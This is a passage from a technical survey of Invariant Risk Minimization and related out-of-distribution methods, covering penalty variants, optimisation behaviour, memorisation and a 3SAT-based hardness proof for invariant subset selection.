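Kamath and colleagues' bad predictor passes the scalar constraint because the two sides of $\mathbb{E}[fY] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]$ can change together across environments. Huh and Baidya instead require the left side to be the same in every environment.

They derive this by considering small changes to the labels instead of the outputs. If $y$ becomes $y + \epsilon\,\psi(y)$, half the squared error changes by about $\epsilon\,(y - f)\,\psi(y)$. Averaged over an environment, this is

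$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - \mathbb{E}^e[f \mid Y]\big)\,\psi(Y)\Big].$$

Suppose the labels have the same distribution everywhere. The change in risk is then the same in all environments for every choice of $\psi$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}^e[f(X) \mid Y] = \mathbb{E}^{e'}[f(X) \mid Y].$$

This condition requires the average output at a given label to be the same across environments, whereas IRM requires this of the average label at a given output. The practical version, MRI-v1, uses only $\psi(y) = y$ and requires $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to be equal across environments.

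For a linear predictor, this is a linear equation in the coefficients, so minimising squared error under it is a convex problem. In the two-bit example, $\mathbb{E}[fY] = aA + bB$, which is the same for two different values of $B$ only if $b = 0$. The scalar constraint's failure therefore does not occur for any $\alpha$, and there is no separate solution at zero where gradient descent could get stuck.

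Huh and Baidya compared the two constraints in image tasks, using either a fixed penalty weight or the augmented Lagrangian method. One task was to recover an angle from a picture of two overlapping waves. The orientation of the coarse wave was the invariant feature, and the orientation of the fine wave was the spurious one. The table gives the test risk, with the last row showing the result for ERM trained on data where the spurious feature carries no information.

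| Method | Wave angle | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, less label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.37 | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, fixed penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, fixed penalty | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| ERM, uninformative spurious feature | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

With a fixed penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the zero predictor, whose risk is 1.00 in the first task and 0.69 in the other two. MRI-v1 had a lower risk than IRMv1 in every column, although the two methods had similar accuracy on Colored MNIST when both used the augmented Lagrangian.

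MRI-v1's weakness is its assumption that the labels and the invariant features each have the same distribution in every environment. Neither does in the linear example. There $\mathbb{E}[fY] = s(a + 2b)$, which takes the values 10 and 20 across environments for the causal predictor, so that predictor violates the constraint. Only predictors with $a = -2b$ satisfy it, and the zero predictor has the lowest risk among them. An exact solver for MRI-v1 would therefore return this useless predictor on the problem that IRM was designed to solve.

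More environments are still necessary. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all $d_s$ spurious features if there are more than $d_s$ training environments in general position. This threshold is close to that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but the result does not require Gaussian features. With $d_s$ or fewer environments, spurious features can combine as they do under IRM. In the earlier case with two environments and spurious means of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, weights in the proportion 2 to 1 give the same $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ in both, so MRI-v1 accepts that combination. Huh and Baidya also report no significant improvement over ERM on VLCS and Terra Incognita, two collections of natural photographs.

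### Matching gradients

Three methods compare gradients between environments without requiring each gradient to be zero. IGA penalises differences between the environments' average gradients. Fish rewards a positive inner product between these gradients, so that a step that helps one environment also helps the others. Fishr compares how much each environment's gradients vary from one example to the next.

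The table applies each to the derivative with respect to a single scale factor on the output, as in IRMv1.

| Method | What it makes alike | Does this make the head optimal everywhere? | Bad two-bit predictor | Causal predictor, linear example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Average gradient | Yes, for convex losses, if the pooled gradient is also zero | Passes, 0 and 0 | Passes, 0 and 0 |
| Fish | Direction of the average gradient | No | No objection, 0 and 0 | No objection, 0 and 0 |
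| Fishr | Variance of the gradient over examples | No | Fails, 0.091 and 0.109 | Fails, 400 and 1,600 |

IGA on a scalar head is thus close to IRMv1 and fails to penalise the same non-invariant predictors. Fishr penalises the bad two-bit predictor, but it behaves like V-REx when the label noise differs between environments, because noisier labels produce more variable gradients.

In practice IGA and Fish use the gradients of all the network's weights, which changes the outcome. For the coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$, the risk gradients at the causal predictor are $(0, -20)$ and $(0, -40)$. IGA penalises this predictor because the gradients differ. The gradients are equal only at $(0, 1)$, the same spurious solution that V-REx finds. At the causal predictor they also point in the same direction, so Fish's measure counts them as aligned, and a descent step in either environment increases the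 weight on $X_2$. None of the three penalties makes up for missing environments, since a spurious feature that behaves identically in all the training environments produces identical gradients.

### Total variation

The total variation of a function is the integral of the size of its gradient, and it is used in image restoration to remove noise. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) shows that IRM in effect minimises the risk plus a squared form of its total variation with respect to the head. The paper proposes a version that uses absolute values instead of squares, which also allows non-smooth risks and feature extractors.

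The two versions treat uneven violations differently. If the derivatives in two environments are 0 and 2, their squares add up to 4, whereas the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2. The absolute values add up to 2 in both cases, so the new version penalises a large violation in one environment less heavily. The paper reports good results for the new version in several OOD tests on synthetic and real data.

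A sum of absolute values is zero exactly when the sum of squares is, so for a scalar head the new penalty is zero for the same predictors as the IRMv1 penalty, including the bad one in the two-bit example. It also does not solve the problem of having too few training environments, because the paper's theory of OOD generalisation requires them to cover all possible environments. That theory requires the penalty weight to vary with the representation as well.

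Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, address the requirement on the weight by treating the weight as a Lagrange multiplier, a coefficient on constraint violations that is adjusted during training. One set of updates changes the model to lower the penalised risk, and an opposing set strengthens the penalty. They give a convergent algorithm and report better results than the 2024 method in most situations. The algorithm may well find a better balance between risk and penalty, but adjusting the multiplier cannot distinguish between two predictors that both have a penalty of zero.

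### Extrapolating the gradient penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply the idea behind MM-REx to the IRMv1 penalty. They start from the bound that if a predictor's summed training risk is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in IRMv1 is at most $2L\delta$ in each environment, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative changes with the head. A network that reaches very low training risk by using spurious features or memorising the data therefore has almost no penalty. They connect this to environments that are too similar, although the bound depends only on the risk.

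Extrapolation needs a quantity that is linear in the data distribution, and the square of an average is not linear. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore compute each environment's penalty by squaring the derivative for each example and then taking the average. One version of their method, mm-IRMv1, minimises the largest weighted combination of these penalties, with negative weights allowed. The other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties across environments to their sum.

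They tested both on a linear model with five causes and five effects of the label. The label noise was the same in the two training environments, while the standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the effects varied. The table gives the mean squared error of the coefficients on the causes, then on the effects.

| Standard deviations | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 / 0.205 | 0.414 / 0.218 | 0.218 / 0.131 |
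| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 / 0.464 | 0.503 / 0.360 | 0.222 / 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 / 0.686 | 1.151 / 0.581 | 1.006 / 0.564 |

The clearest gain is in the middle row. In the first row, the standard deviation of IRMv1's error on the causes is 0.840, so the difference could be due to chance. In the last row, where the environments are most alike, all three methods do worse than a predictor that always outputs zero, which would score 1 / 0 because the true coefficients on the causes are all 1. With extrapolation, the environments can be more alike before the predictor fails, but it still fails when they are similar enough.

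On images, with an 18-layer network, v-IRMv1 did better than mm-IRMv1, reversing their earlier order. Average accuracy over Colored MNIST, Colored Fashion MNIST, PACS and VLCS was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for v-IRMv1 and 68.0% for mm-IRMv1. Most of v-IRMv1's gain over IRMv1 came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the poor result of mm-IRMv1 to the maximum in its penalty, because the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly during training, which makes the gradient jump. In the last 50 passes through Colored MNIST, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero while those of the new versions stayed higher, but IRMv1 had worse test accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy).

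Squaring before averaging overestimates the penalty in the same way as IRMv1 with a batch size of one, which the bound does not account for. With noisy labels, the intended predictor therefore no longer has a penalty of zero. In the linear example, the causal predictor's penalties are 400 and 1,600, while the zero predictor's are still zero. When the penalties are summed, the zero predictor has a lower objective than the causal predictor for any $\lambda$ above 0.015.

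The scalar constraint still fails at moderate settings. In the two-bit example, the intended predictor has a penalty of 0.230 in each environment, while the bad one has penalties of only 0.091 and 0.109. The penalty in mm-IRMv1 favours the intended predictor only if the negative weights are allowed to go below about $-6.5$.

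## Whether gradient descent reaches the invariant solution

In the linear example, minimising the risk under the hard scalar constraint gives the causal predictor. In practice, training replaces the hard constraint with a penalty of finite weight, starts from particular initial parameters and stops after a limited number of steps. Any of these can leave the result away from the intended solution, even when the environments are sufficient to identify it.

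### What a finite λ leaves behind

Take the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ again, with environments $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, and write $q = a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b$. The derivative that IRMv1 squares is $2(sq + b^2)$, so the summed penalty is

$$4\left[(10q + b^2)^2 + (20q + b^2)^2\right].$$

For a given $b$, training can still adjust $a$, and through it $q$. The penalty is smallest at $q = -0.06b^2$, where it equals $0.8b^4$. Near the causal predictor $(1, 0)$, the summed risk is about $30 - 60b$. Raising $b$ slightly above zero therefore lowers the risk in proportion to $b$, while the penalty grows only with its fourth power. The causal predictor is not a minimum of the IRMv1 objective for any finite $\lambda$. Setting the derivative of $-60b + 0.8\lambda b^4$ to zero gives the leftover weight on $X_2$ when $\lambda$ is large:

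$$b \approx \left(\frac{18.75}{\lambda}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The table shows the exact minimiser for several values of $\lambda$. These figures are a direct calculation for the example, not published results.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.457 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 23.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 28.5 |
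| 100,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 29.7 |

Halving the leftover weight on $X_2$ requires making $\lambda$ eight times as large. At $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ the weight is small, but it still adds about 26,000 to every prediction when $X_2$ is set to one million, as in the earlier test.

The decline is this slow because the two constraint ellipses touch at the causal predictor without crossing. With a squared penalty, the error in a well-behaved constrained problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Here no finite Lagrange multipliers can balance the risk, because both constraints have gradients along $a$ only, while the risk falls along $b$. If the variance of $X_1$ stayed at 10 and only the label noise changed between environments, from 10 to 20, the constraints would cross at an angle. Optimisation near the causal predictor would then be easier, with a leftover weight of about $0.15/\lambda$.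 But the causal predictor would be harder to identify, because that pair of environments also admits the predictor $-0.113X_1 + X_2$, which satisfies the scalar constraint exactly and has a summed risk of 2.3, compared with 30 for the causal predictor.

A larger $\lambda$ also slows descent. At $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, the minimum lies in a narrow, bending valley whose walls curve nearly 700,000 times as sharply as its floor. Plain gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the walls, so it would need on the order of a million steps to reduce a remaining error along the floor tenfold. Each halving of the leftover weight multiplies this number of steps by about four. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate help only to a limited extent because the valley bends.

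The starting point also matters. The valley floor runs from close to the ERM solution to the causal predictor, so a run that starts from ERM can follow it as $\lambda$ rises. A separate valley passes through the zero predictor. With $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, a run that starts near zero settles close to the zero predictor, where the objective is about 60, compared with a best value of 28.8. The lowest pass between the two valleys has an objective of nearly 1,500.

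### Penalties that remove a feature and penalties that shrink it

Some penalties can push a spurious weight to exactly zero at a finite strength. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, predict which penalties do this by expanding each objective around zero reliance on the spurious feature, a method borrowed from Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics.

Their basic model predicts the label from one feature $X$ as $w\theta X$, where $w$ and $\theta$ are the weights of two successive layers. It is called bilinear because it is linear in each weight separately. The product $\beta = w\theta$, the loading, measures how much the model uses the feature. Apart from a constant, the objective is

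$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}m\beta^2 - c\beta\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu\left(w^2 + \theta^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\left(\lambda_2 w^2 + \lambda_4\beta^2\right).$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, $m$ the curvature of the ordinary loss, $\mu$ the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. The strength $\lambda_2$ belongs to a quadratic penalty on $w$, and $\lambda_4$ to a penalty that is quartic in the two weights together. The loading at the minimum is

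$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left(0,\; |c| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\right)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

The quadratic penalty lowers the numerator, which reaches zero at a finite strength. The quartic one only enlarges the denominator. With $c = 0.5$, $m = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, which are the settings of one of their experiments, the formula gives these loadings:

| Strength | Quadratic penalty only | Quartic penalty only |
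|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

A stable feature survives the quadratic penalty if its threshold is higher, which requires a strong relation to the label relative to its sensitivity. Any penalty strength between the two thresholds then removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one. IGA is mainly quadratic, as are methods that match the average features of different environments. Fishr and IRMv1 are quartic. V-REx is also quartic if the zero predictor has the same risk in every environment. In the linear example, these risks differ, so the expansion contains a term that rewards the use of $X_2$, which agrees with V-REx's tendency to copy $X_2$ there.

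These penalties are quartic in $w$ and $\theta$ jointly, so their lowest-order term is usually $\beta^2$, and the leftover loading falls as $1/\lambda$. In the linear example, the overlap between $X_1$ and $X_2$ cancels the $\beta^2$ term, so the lowest-order term is $b^4$ and the loading falls more slowly, as $\lambda^{-1/3}$.

For a single feature with mean square $v_e$ and covariance $c_e$ with the label, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises in environment $e$ is proportional to $\beta(v_e\beta - c_e)$. The penalty is therefore zero at $\beta = 0$ and small when $\beta$ is close to $c_e/v_e$, the coefficient that fits the environment best. Wang and colleagues predict that the penalty's higher-order terms cause non-monotonic paths and sharp drops.

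For example, a drop can arise when $v_e = 1$ in both environments and $c_e$ is $0.8$ in one and $0.6$ in the other. The penalty, which is the average of the squared derivatives, is 0.0049 at the ERM solution $\beta = 0.7$, rises to 0.016 at $\beta = 0.35$ and falls to zero at $\beta = 0$. With half the squared error as the risk, the global minimum of the objective stays near $\beta = 0.69$ until $\lambda$ reaches about 50, then jumps to $\beta = 0.015$. Gradient descent that starts from the ERM solution would stay near 0.69 however large $\lambda$ became, because the penalty rises before it falls as $\beta$ decreases from there to zero.

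Wang and colleagues trained the bilinear model and small ReLU networks on data with a stable feature, a spurious one and four noise inputs. Both followed the predicted types of path. Penalties on differences in average features removed the spurious feature at a finite strength, V-REx and Fishr shrank it gradually, and IRMv1 followed a non-monotonic path. These changes happened at different strengths in different networks. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the methods that match averages also damaged the stable feature sooner, because its sample averages differed between environments by chance.

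They then used MNIST digits with 25% label noise and a bright marker in one corner as the spurious feature. The marker's relation to the label reversed in the test environments. The four training environments shared the same digit images in one setting, and each had its own in the other. The table gives the marker's effect on the output relative to ERM, then two values of AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Digit AUC measures how well the model recognises the digits with the marker's effect averaged out.

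| Images in each environment | Method and strength | Marker effect | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | V-REx, 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr, 30,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

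When the environments contained identical images, several methods almost eliminated the marker and kept the digits, though IRMv1 damaged the digit features earlier than those methods did. The same methods did much worse when the images differed between environments, even though the digits and label errors still matched. Each environment also had only a quarter as many images. All of these penalties respond to sampling differences in a stable feature as they would to environmental change.

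The theory describes the objective only near zero loading, but a run that starts from ERM begins with a large loading, and the jump in the small case also lies outside the theory's range. For ReLU networks, the expansion holds only while the same units stay active. The theory also concerns the resting points of the objective, and Wang and colleagues deliberately do not address whether a network discovers the stable feature.

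### How much ordinary training to do first

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured how strongly the outcome depends on the starting point. They trained nine methods on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1, V-REx, Fish, IGA and Fishr, after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs (passes through the data) of ERM. For each run they tried five penalty weights and stopped at the epoch with the best test accuracy, an advantage practitioners would not have.

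All nine methods failed at every penalty weight when training started from a random initialisation. Pretraining with ERM helped, but the best length of pretraining differed between methods with no clear pattern, and too much could reduce accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Even with the best length, no method matched the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained on images without colour.

One possible explanation comes from the two-bit problem, where Zhang and colleagues mapped the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and spectral decoupling (which penalises large outputs) with $\alpha = 0.1$ and training environments at $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.3$. All three penalties are low where the outputs are close to zero, which is where a network with small random weights starts. ERM moves the network away from this trap, but the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often climbs or follows a long, narrow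 ravine. For IRMv1, however, these settings also fall in the range where the scalar constraint selects the wrong predictor, so even a perfect solver would not reach the invariant solution. The map therefore shows obstacles to optimisation but does not separate their effect from that of the constraint.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started six methods from a network trained on images without colour, so that it already used only shape, and gave each method its largest penalty weight. Accuracy in the test environment still declined during training as the networks began to use colour. They suggest that either the constraints have spurious solutions or the penalties are too weak to keep the network at the invariant solution. The linear example shows that the second problem can occur on its own. A run that starts exactly at $(1, 0)$ with $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ drifts to a weight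 of 0.026 on $X_2$, because the gradient of the penalty is zero there but the gradient of the risk is not. A penalty can therefore be too weak to keep the weights at the invariant solution even when it is too strong for training from random weights.

### Building the features before choosing among them

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to give the network a varied set of features before any invariance penalty applies. Their algorithm, nicknamed Bonsai, works as follows for two rounds of discovery:

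1. Train a network on the pooled data in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights to minimise the larger of the average losses on the two groups.
4. Train a third network whose shared representation has two linear heads, one to reproduce the predictions of each earlier network.
5. Keep this representation, and train a new head on it with IRMv1 or another method.

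On Colored MNIST the first network relies mainly on colour, so the images it gets wrong are mostly those with a misleading colour. A second network that also used colour would do very badly on that group. Shape gives the right label for about 75% of the images in both groups, so it suits the new objective better. Steps 1 to 4 never use the environment labels. They produce a representation that contains both features, and the last step chooses between them.

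The table gives test accuracy (%) for each method from different starting points. In the last row, training could change only the head.

| Starting point | IRMv1 | V-REx | Fishr | IGA | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 27.3 ± 0.4 |
| After ERM | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 0.9 | 50.7 ± 4.2 | 27.3 ± 0.4 |
| Bonsai | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 43.4 ± 2.8 |
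| Bonsai, frozen | 69.9 ± 0.6 | 69.9 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 0.8 | 70.0 ± 0.8 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |

With the frozen representation, all four invariance methods score about 70%, and IGA improves by almost 20 points over the ERM start. For IRMv1, the gain over a well-chosen ERM start is only one point, and without freezing the new start is worse. The pretraining length for the ERM start was chosen using the test set, which favours that start, so the real advantage is probably larger. ERM on the same frozen features reaches only 35.6%, so the penalty is still what keeps the classifier from relying on colour.

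A method that selects whatever feature the first network missed would also succeed here, but only because of this dataset's noise levels. Zhang and colleagues reversed those levels so that shape predicted the label better than colour in training. On the frozen features, IRMv1 then reached 80.3% and V-REx 84.0%, while a method that targets the second-easiest feature fell to 51.0%.

The result was different on Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The researchers used a fourth hospital for training decisions and a fifth for testing. With the ERM start, IRMv1 reached 68.5% and V-REx 69.1%, with standard deviations of 6 and 13 points respectively. On frozen features from two rounds of discovery, IRMv1 reached 79.1%, V-REx 79.5% and plain ERM 78.6%. Nearly all of the improvement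 therefore came from the features rather than the invariance penalty. A third round lowered the results to between 73% and 76%, because the features it added were weaker and the final network had to fit them into the same space.

### Treating risk and invariance as separate objectives

Zhang and colleagues change where training starts, while Pareto IRM, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes how each step trades risk against invariance. Near the intended solution, the gradients of the risk and the invariance penalty point in opposite directions. Training stops at the leftover point in the linear example because increasing $b$ there would lower the risk at a rate of 57 per unit and raise the weighted penalty at the same rate. Chen and colleagues measured such conflicts between the ERM gradient and the gradients of several invariance penalties over a range of penalty weights.

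They also point out that no fixed $\lambda$ can reach some of the possible trade-offs. Suppose a model had only three options:

| Option | Risk | Penalty | Risk + λ × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | $0.2 + \lambda$ |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | $0.7 + 0.4\lambda$ |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | $1.0$ |

None of the three is better than another on both counts, so all are Pareto optimal. But B beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.75, and beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.83, so no value of $\lambda$ selects B. This happens whenever the Pareto front, the curve of best trade-offs, is not convex.

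The argument applies to compromises in the middle of the front. If the aim were a penalty of exactly zero, as in option C, a large enough $\lambda$ would bring the solution close to it whatever the shape of the front. Chen and colleagues consider compromises that permit small violations because noisy data rarely allow a penalty of exactly zero.

Pareto IRM uses three objectives: the average risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. The last is there to exclude the bad predictor in the two-bit problem. The user gives each objective a preference $p_i$, and training looks for a Pareto optimal point where the products $p_i L_i$ are all equal, with $L_i$ the value of objective $i$. A higher preference therefore asks for a lower loss. Training has two phases:

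1. Minimise the risk alone, as in ERM pretraining.
2. At each later step, compute the gradient of every objective and the direction that would bring the products closest to equality. Choose weights for the gradients so that their combination follows this direction as closely as possible, and check that it also reduces the objective that is furthest out of balance. Take a step and repeat.

The penalty weights therefore change at every step, whereas IRMv1 uses one $\lambda$ or a fixed schedule. To save computation, the method can compute the weights from the head's gradients alone.

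In most experiments the preferences were 1 for the risk, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for V-REx. With a risk of 0.56, the products of preference and loss would be equal only if the IRMv1 penalty were about $6 \times 10^{-11}$. An ideal shape-only classifier on Colored MNIST would not meet that target, because sampling noise alone gives it an expected squared derivative of about $9 \times 10^{-6}$ on 25,000 images. In effect, these preferences make the optimiser reduce the penalties as far as it can, so it can still fit noise. Chen and colleagues found, however, that the results were not sensitive to the exact preference values.

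The table gives test accuracy (%) on Colored MNIST and on the version with less label noise, where the scalar constraint is known to fail. "Fixed weights" means the same three objectives with constant penalty weights.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Less label noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| Fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
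| Pareto IRM | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Trained without colour | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptive weights improve on fixed ones by 3.4 and 2.1 points, and an extensive search over pretraining lengths and fixed penalty weights on the second dataset found nothing better than Pareto IRM. But V-REx alone comes within a point of Pareto IRM on both datasets, so most of the seven-point gain over IRMv1 in the last column comes from the change of objective rather than the solver.

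A regression test gives stronger evidence for the combination. The label was $\sin(X_1) + 1$ and did not depend on a second input, $X_2$. The two training environments overlapped for $X_1$ between $-2$ and $2$. In the overlap, predictions from IRMv1 and V-REx still varied with $X_2$, while those from Pareto IRM hardly did. In one comparison on Camelyon17, Pareto IRM reached 74.0%, IRMv1 64.2% and ERM 70.3%, but the standard deviations were between 6 and 8 points.

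Adding V-REx can also do harm. In the linear example, no predictor makes both penalties zero. The IRMv1 penalty is zero only at the causal predictor and the zero predictor, whose risks have variances of 25 and 100. The V-REx penalty is zero only at the predictor that copies $X_2$, where the summed IRMv1 penalty is 8. A solver that gives V-REx the highest preference would move towards copying $X_2$, and would do so more reliably if it balanced the objectives better.

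### When a network fits every training example

All of these methods measure invariance on the training examples, and a large network can make that measurement useless by memorising the labels. With squared error, the derivative in IRMv1 is twice the average of $f(f - Y)$. After memorisation, $f = Y$ for every training example, so the derivative is zero in every environment, regardless of which features the network would use on a new image. The risks are also all zero, so the V-REx variance penalty is zero too.

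Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but it gets close enough. The table compares the ideal shape-only classifier with a network that has memorised every label and gives a logit of 10 in favour of the correct label. Both are evaluated on an environment of 25,000 Colored MNIST images with $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Expected weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.56 | 0.9 |
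| Memorised | 0.00005 | 0.02 |

The memorising network does better on both terms of the objective, so no increase in $\lambda$ would give the shape-only classifier the lower total. Sampling noise keeps the shape-only classifier's penalty above zero, and a larger $\lambda$ would give that noise more weight too. A solver can therefore minimise its objective without rejecting colour, which may explain why IRMv1 did worse on the smaller training sets that Bae and colleagues tried.

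Lin and co-authors proposed Bayesian IRM, one of two methods from 2022 that address this directly. They argue that IRM turns into ERM once a network overfits, and report that IRM methods perform markedly worse when the network is slightly larger or there is slightly less data. Their method replaces the single head with a posterior distribution over heads, which gives more probability to those that explain the data well. It fits one distribution to all the data and one to each environment. For each environment, the penalty is the difference between how well heads from the two distributions explain that environment's data. This penalty vanishes more slowly because a whole range of heads is unlikely to sit where every derivative happens to be zero, as a single head can.

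The difference can still be zero if the representation has memorised the labels, so that its features separate the two classes equally well in every environment, because the distributions over heads then agree. Averaging over heads therefore protects more against overfitting in the head than in the representation.

Sparse IRM, which Zhou and co-authors proposed, restricts the representation by limiting how many of the network's weights can be active at any point in training, so that the network lacks the capacity to memorise individual examples. Cutting weights only after training would be riskier, because the trained network might already rely too little on the invariant features. But a limit on size does not ensure that the network keeps those features. On Colored MNIST, a network can detect colour with far fewer weights than shape, so the limit alone would favour colour, and the invariance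 penalty has to counteract this.

In the seven-dataset comparison in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, both methods made modest gains over IRMv1. Even on the datasets where one of them was the most accurate earlier method, it beat IRMv1 by at most 1.5 points. The comparison used small batches, which may have left less overfitting to correct.

Freezing the representation, as Zhang and colleagues did, also limits memorisation. On Colored MNIST, this leaves only the last layer trainable, with about 390 weights for 50,000 images, and a linear layer of that size cannot fit 25% random label noise. This may partly explain why IRMv1 did better with their frozen features than when the same features were trained further. However, freezing also restricts IRMv1 to the features that the earlier discovery rounds happened to find.

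## Proofs that recovery can be computationally hard

The failures described so far came from a weak constraint, too few environments or an optimiser that stopped in the wrong place. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, study a version of the problem that selects from a given list of inputs, as invariant causal prediction does. They prove that no algorithm can quickly find the invariant predictor in every case where the data determine it, unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false.

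### The decision problem

Let $\Sigma^e$ be the covariance matrix of the $d$ inputs in environment $e$, and $u^e$ the vector of their covariances with the label. The least-squares coefficients on a subset $S$ of the inputs are

$$\beta^{(e,S)} = (\Sigma^e_S)^{-1} u^e_S.$$

The decision problem is to determine, given $\Sigma^1$, $\Sigma^2$, $u^1$ and $u^2$, whether there is a non-empty subset $S$ with $\beta^{(1,S)} = \beta^{(2,S)} \neq 0$. In the linear example with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, such a subset exists because $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. The covariances are exact, so there is no sampling noise.

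Gu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $d$) would give us a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Turning a logic puzzle into two environments

The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Seven of the eight possible combinations of values for a clause's three variables satisfy that clause. The construction has one input for each satisfying combination of each clause, plus one extra, so $m$ clauses give $d = 7m + 1$ inputs.

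In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has a covariance of 1 with the label. The best coefficients on any subset are therefore all 1, so an invariant subset must also have best coefficients of 1 in the second environment.

There, every input has variance $5d$. Two ordinary inputs have covariance 1 if they conflict, either because they belong to the same clause or because they give a shared variable opposite values, and 0 otherwise. Each ordinary input has covariance ½ with the extra one. The covariance with the label is $5d + ½$ for an ordinary input and $5d + m/2$ for the extra one. With all coefficients equal to 1, the least-squares equations become:

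- For each chosen ordinary input, $5d$ + (number of chosen inputs it conflicts with) + (½ if $S$ contains the extra input) $= 5d + ½$.
- For the extra input, $5d$ + ½ × (number of chosen ordinary inputs) $= 5d + m/2$.

The number of conflicts is an integer, so the first equation holds only if $S$ contains the extra input and has no conflicts. The second then requires exactly $m$ ordinary inputs. Since two inputs from one clause would conflict, $S$ must contain one combination per clause. These combinations must also agree, so together they satisfy the formula. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives an invariant subset.

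A formula with 100 clauses produces 701 inputs, which have about $10^{211}$ subsets. Every invariant subset has 101 members, so searching only smaller subsets would not find one.

The number of invariant subsets equals the number of satisfying assignments. The problem stays hard even if there is at most one invariant subset (under a randomised version of the argument), so the difficulty does not come from having many solutions. It also stays hard if the residual variance must be equal across environments, as invariant causal prediction requires, or if each input correlates with only a few others.

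### What this means for estimation error

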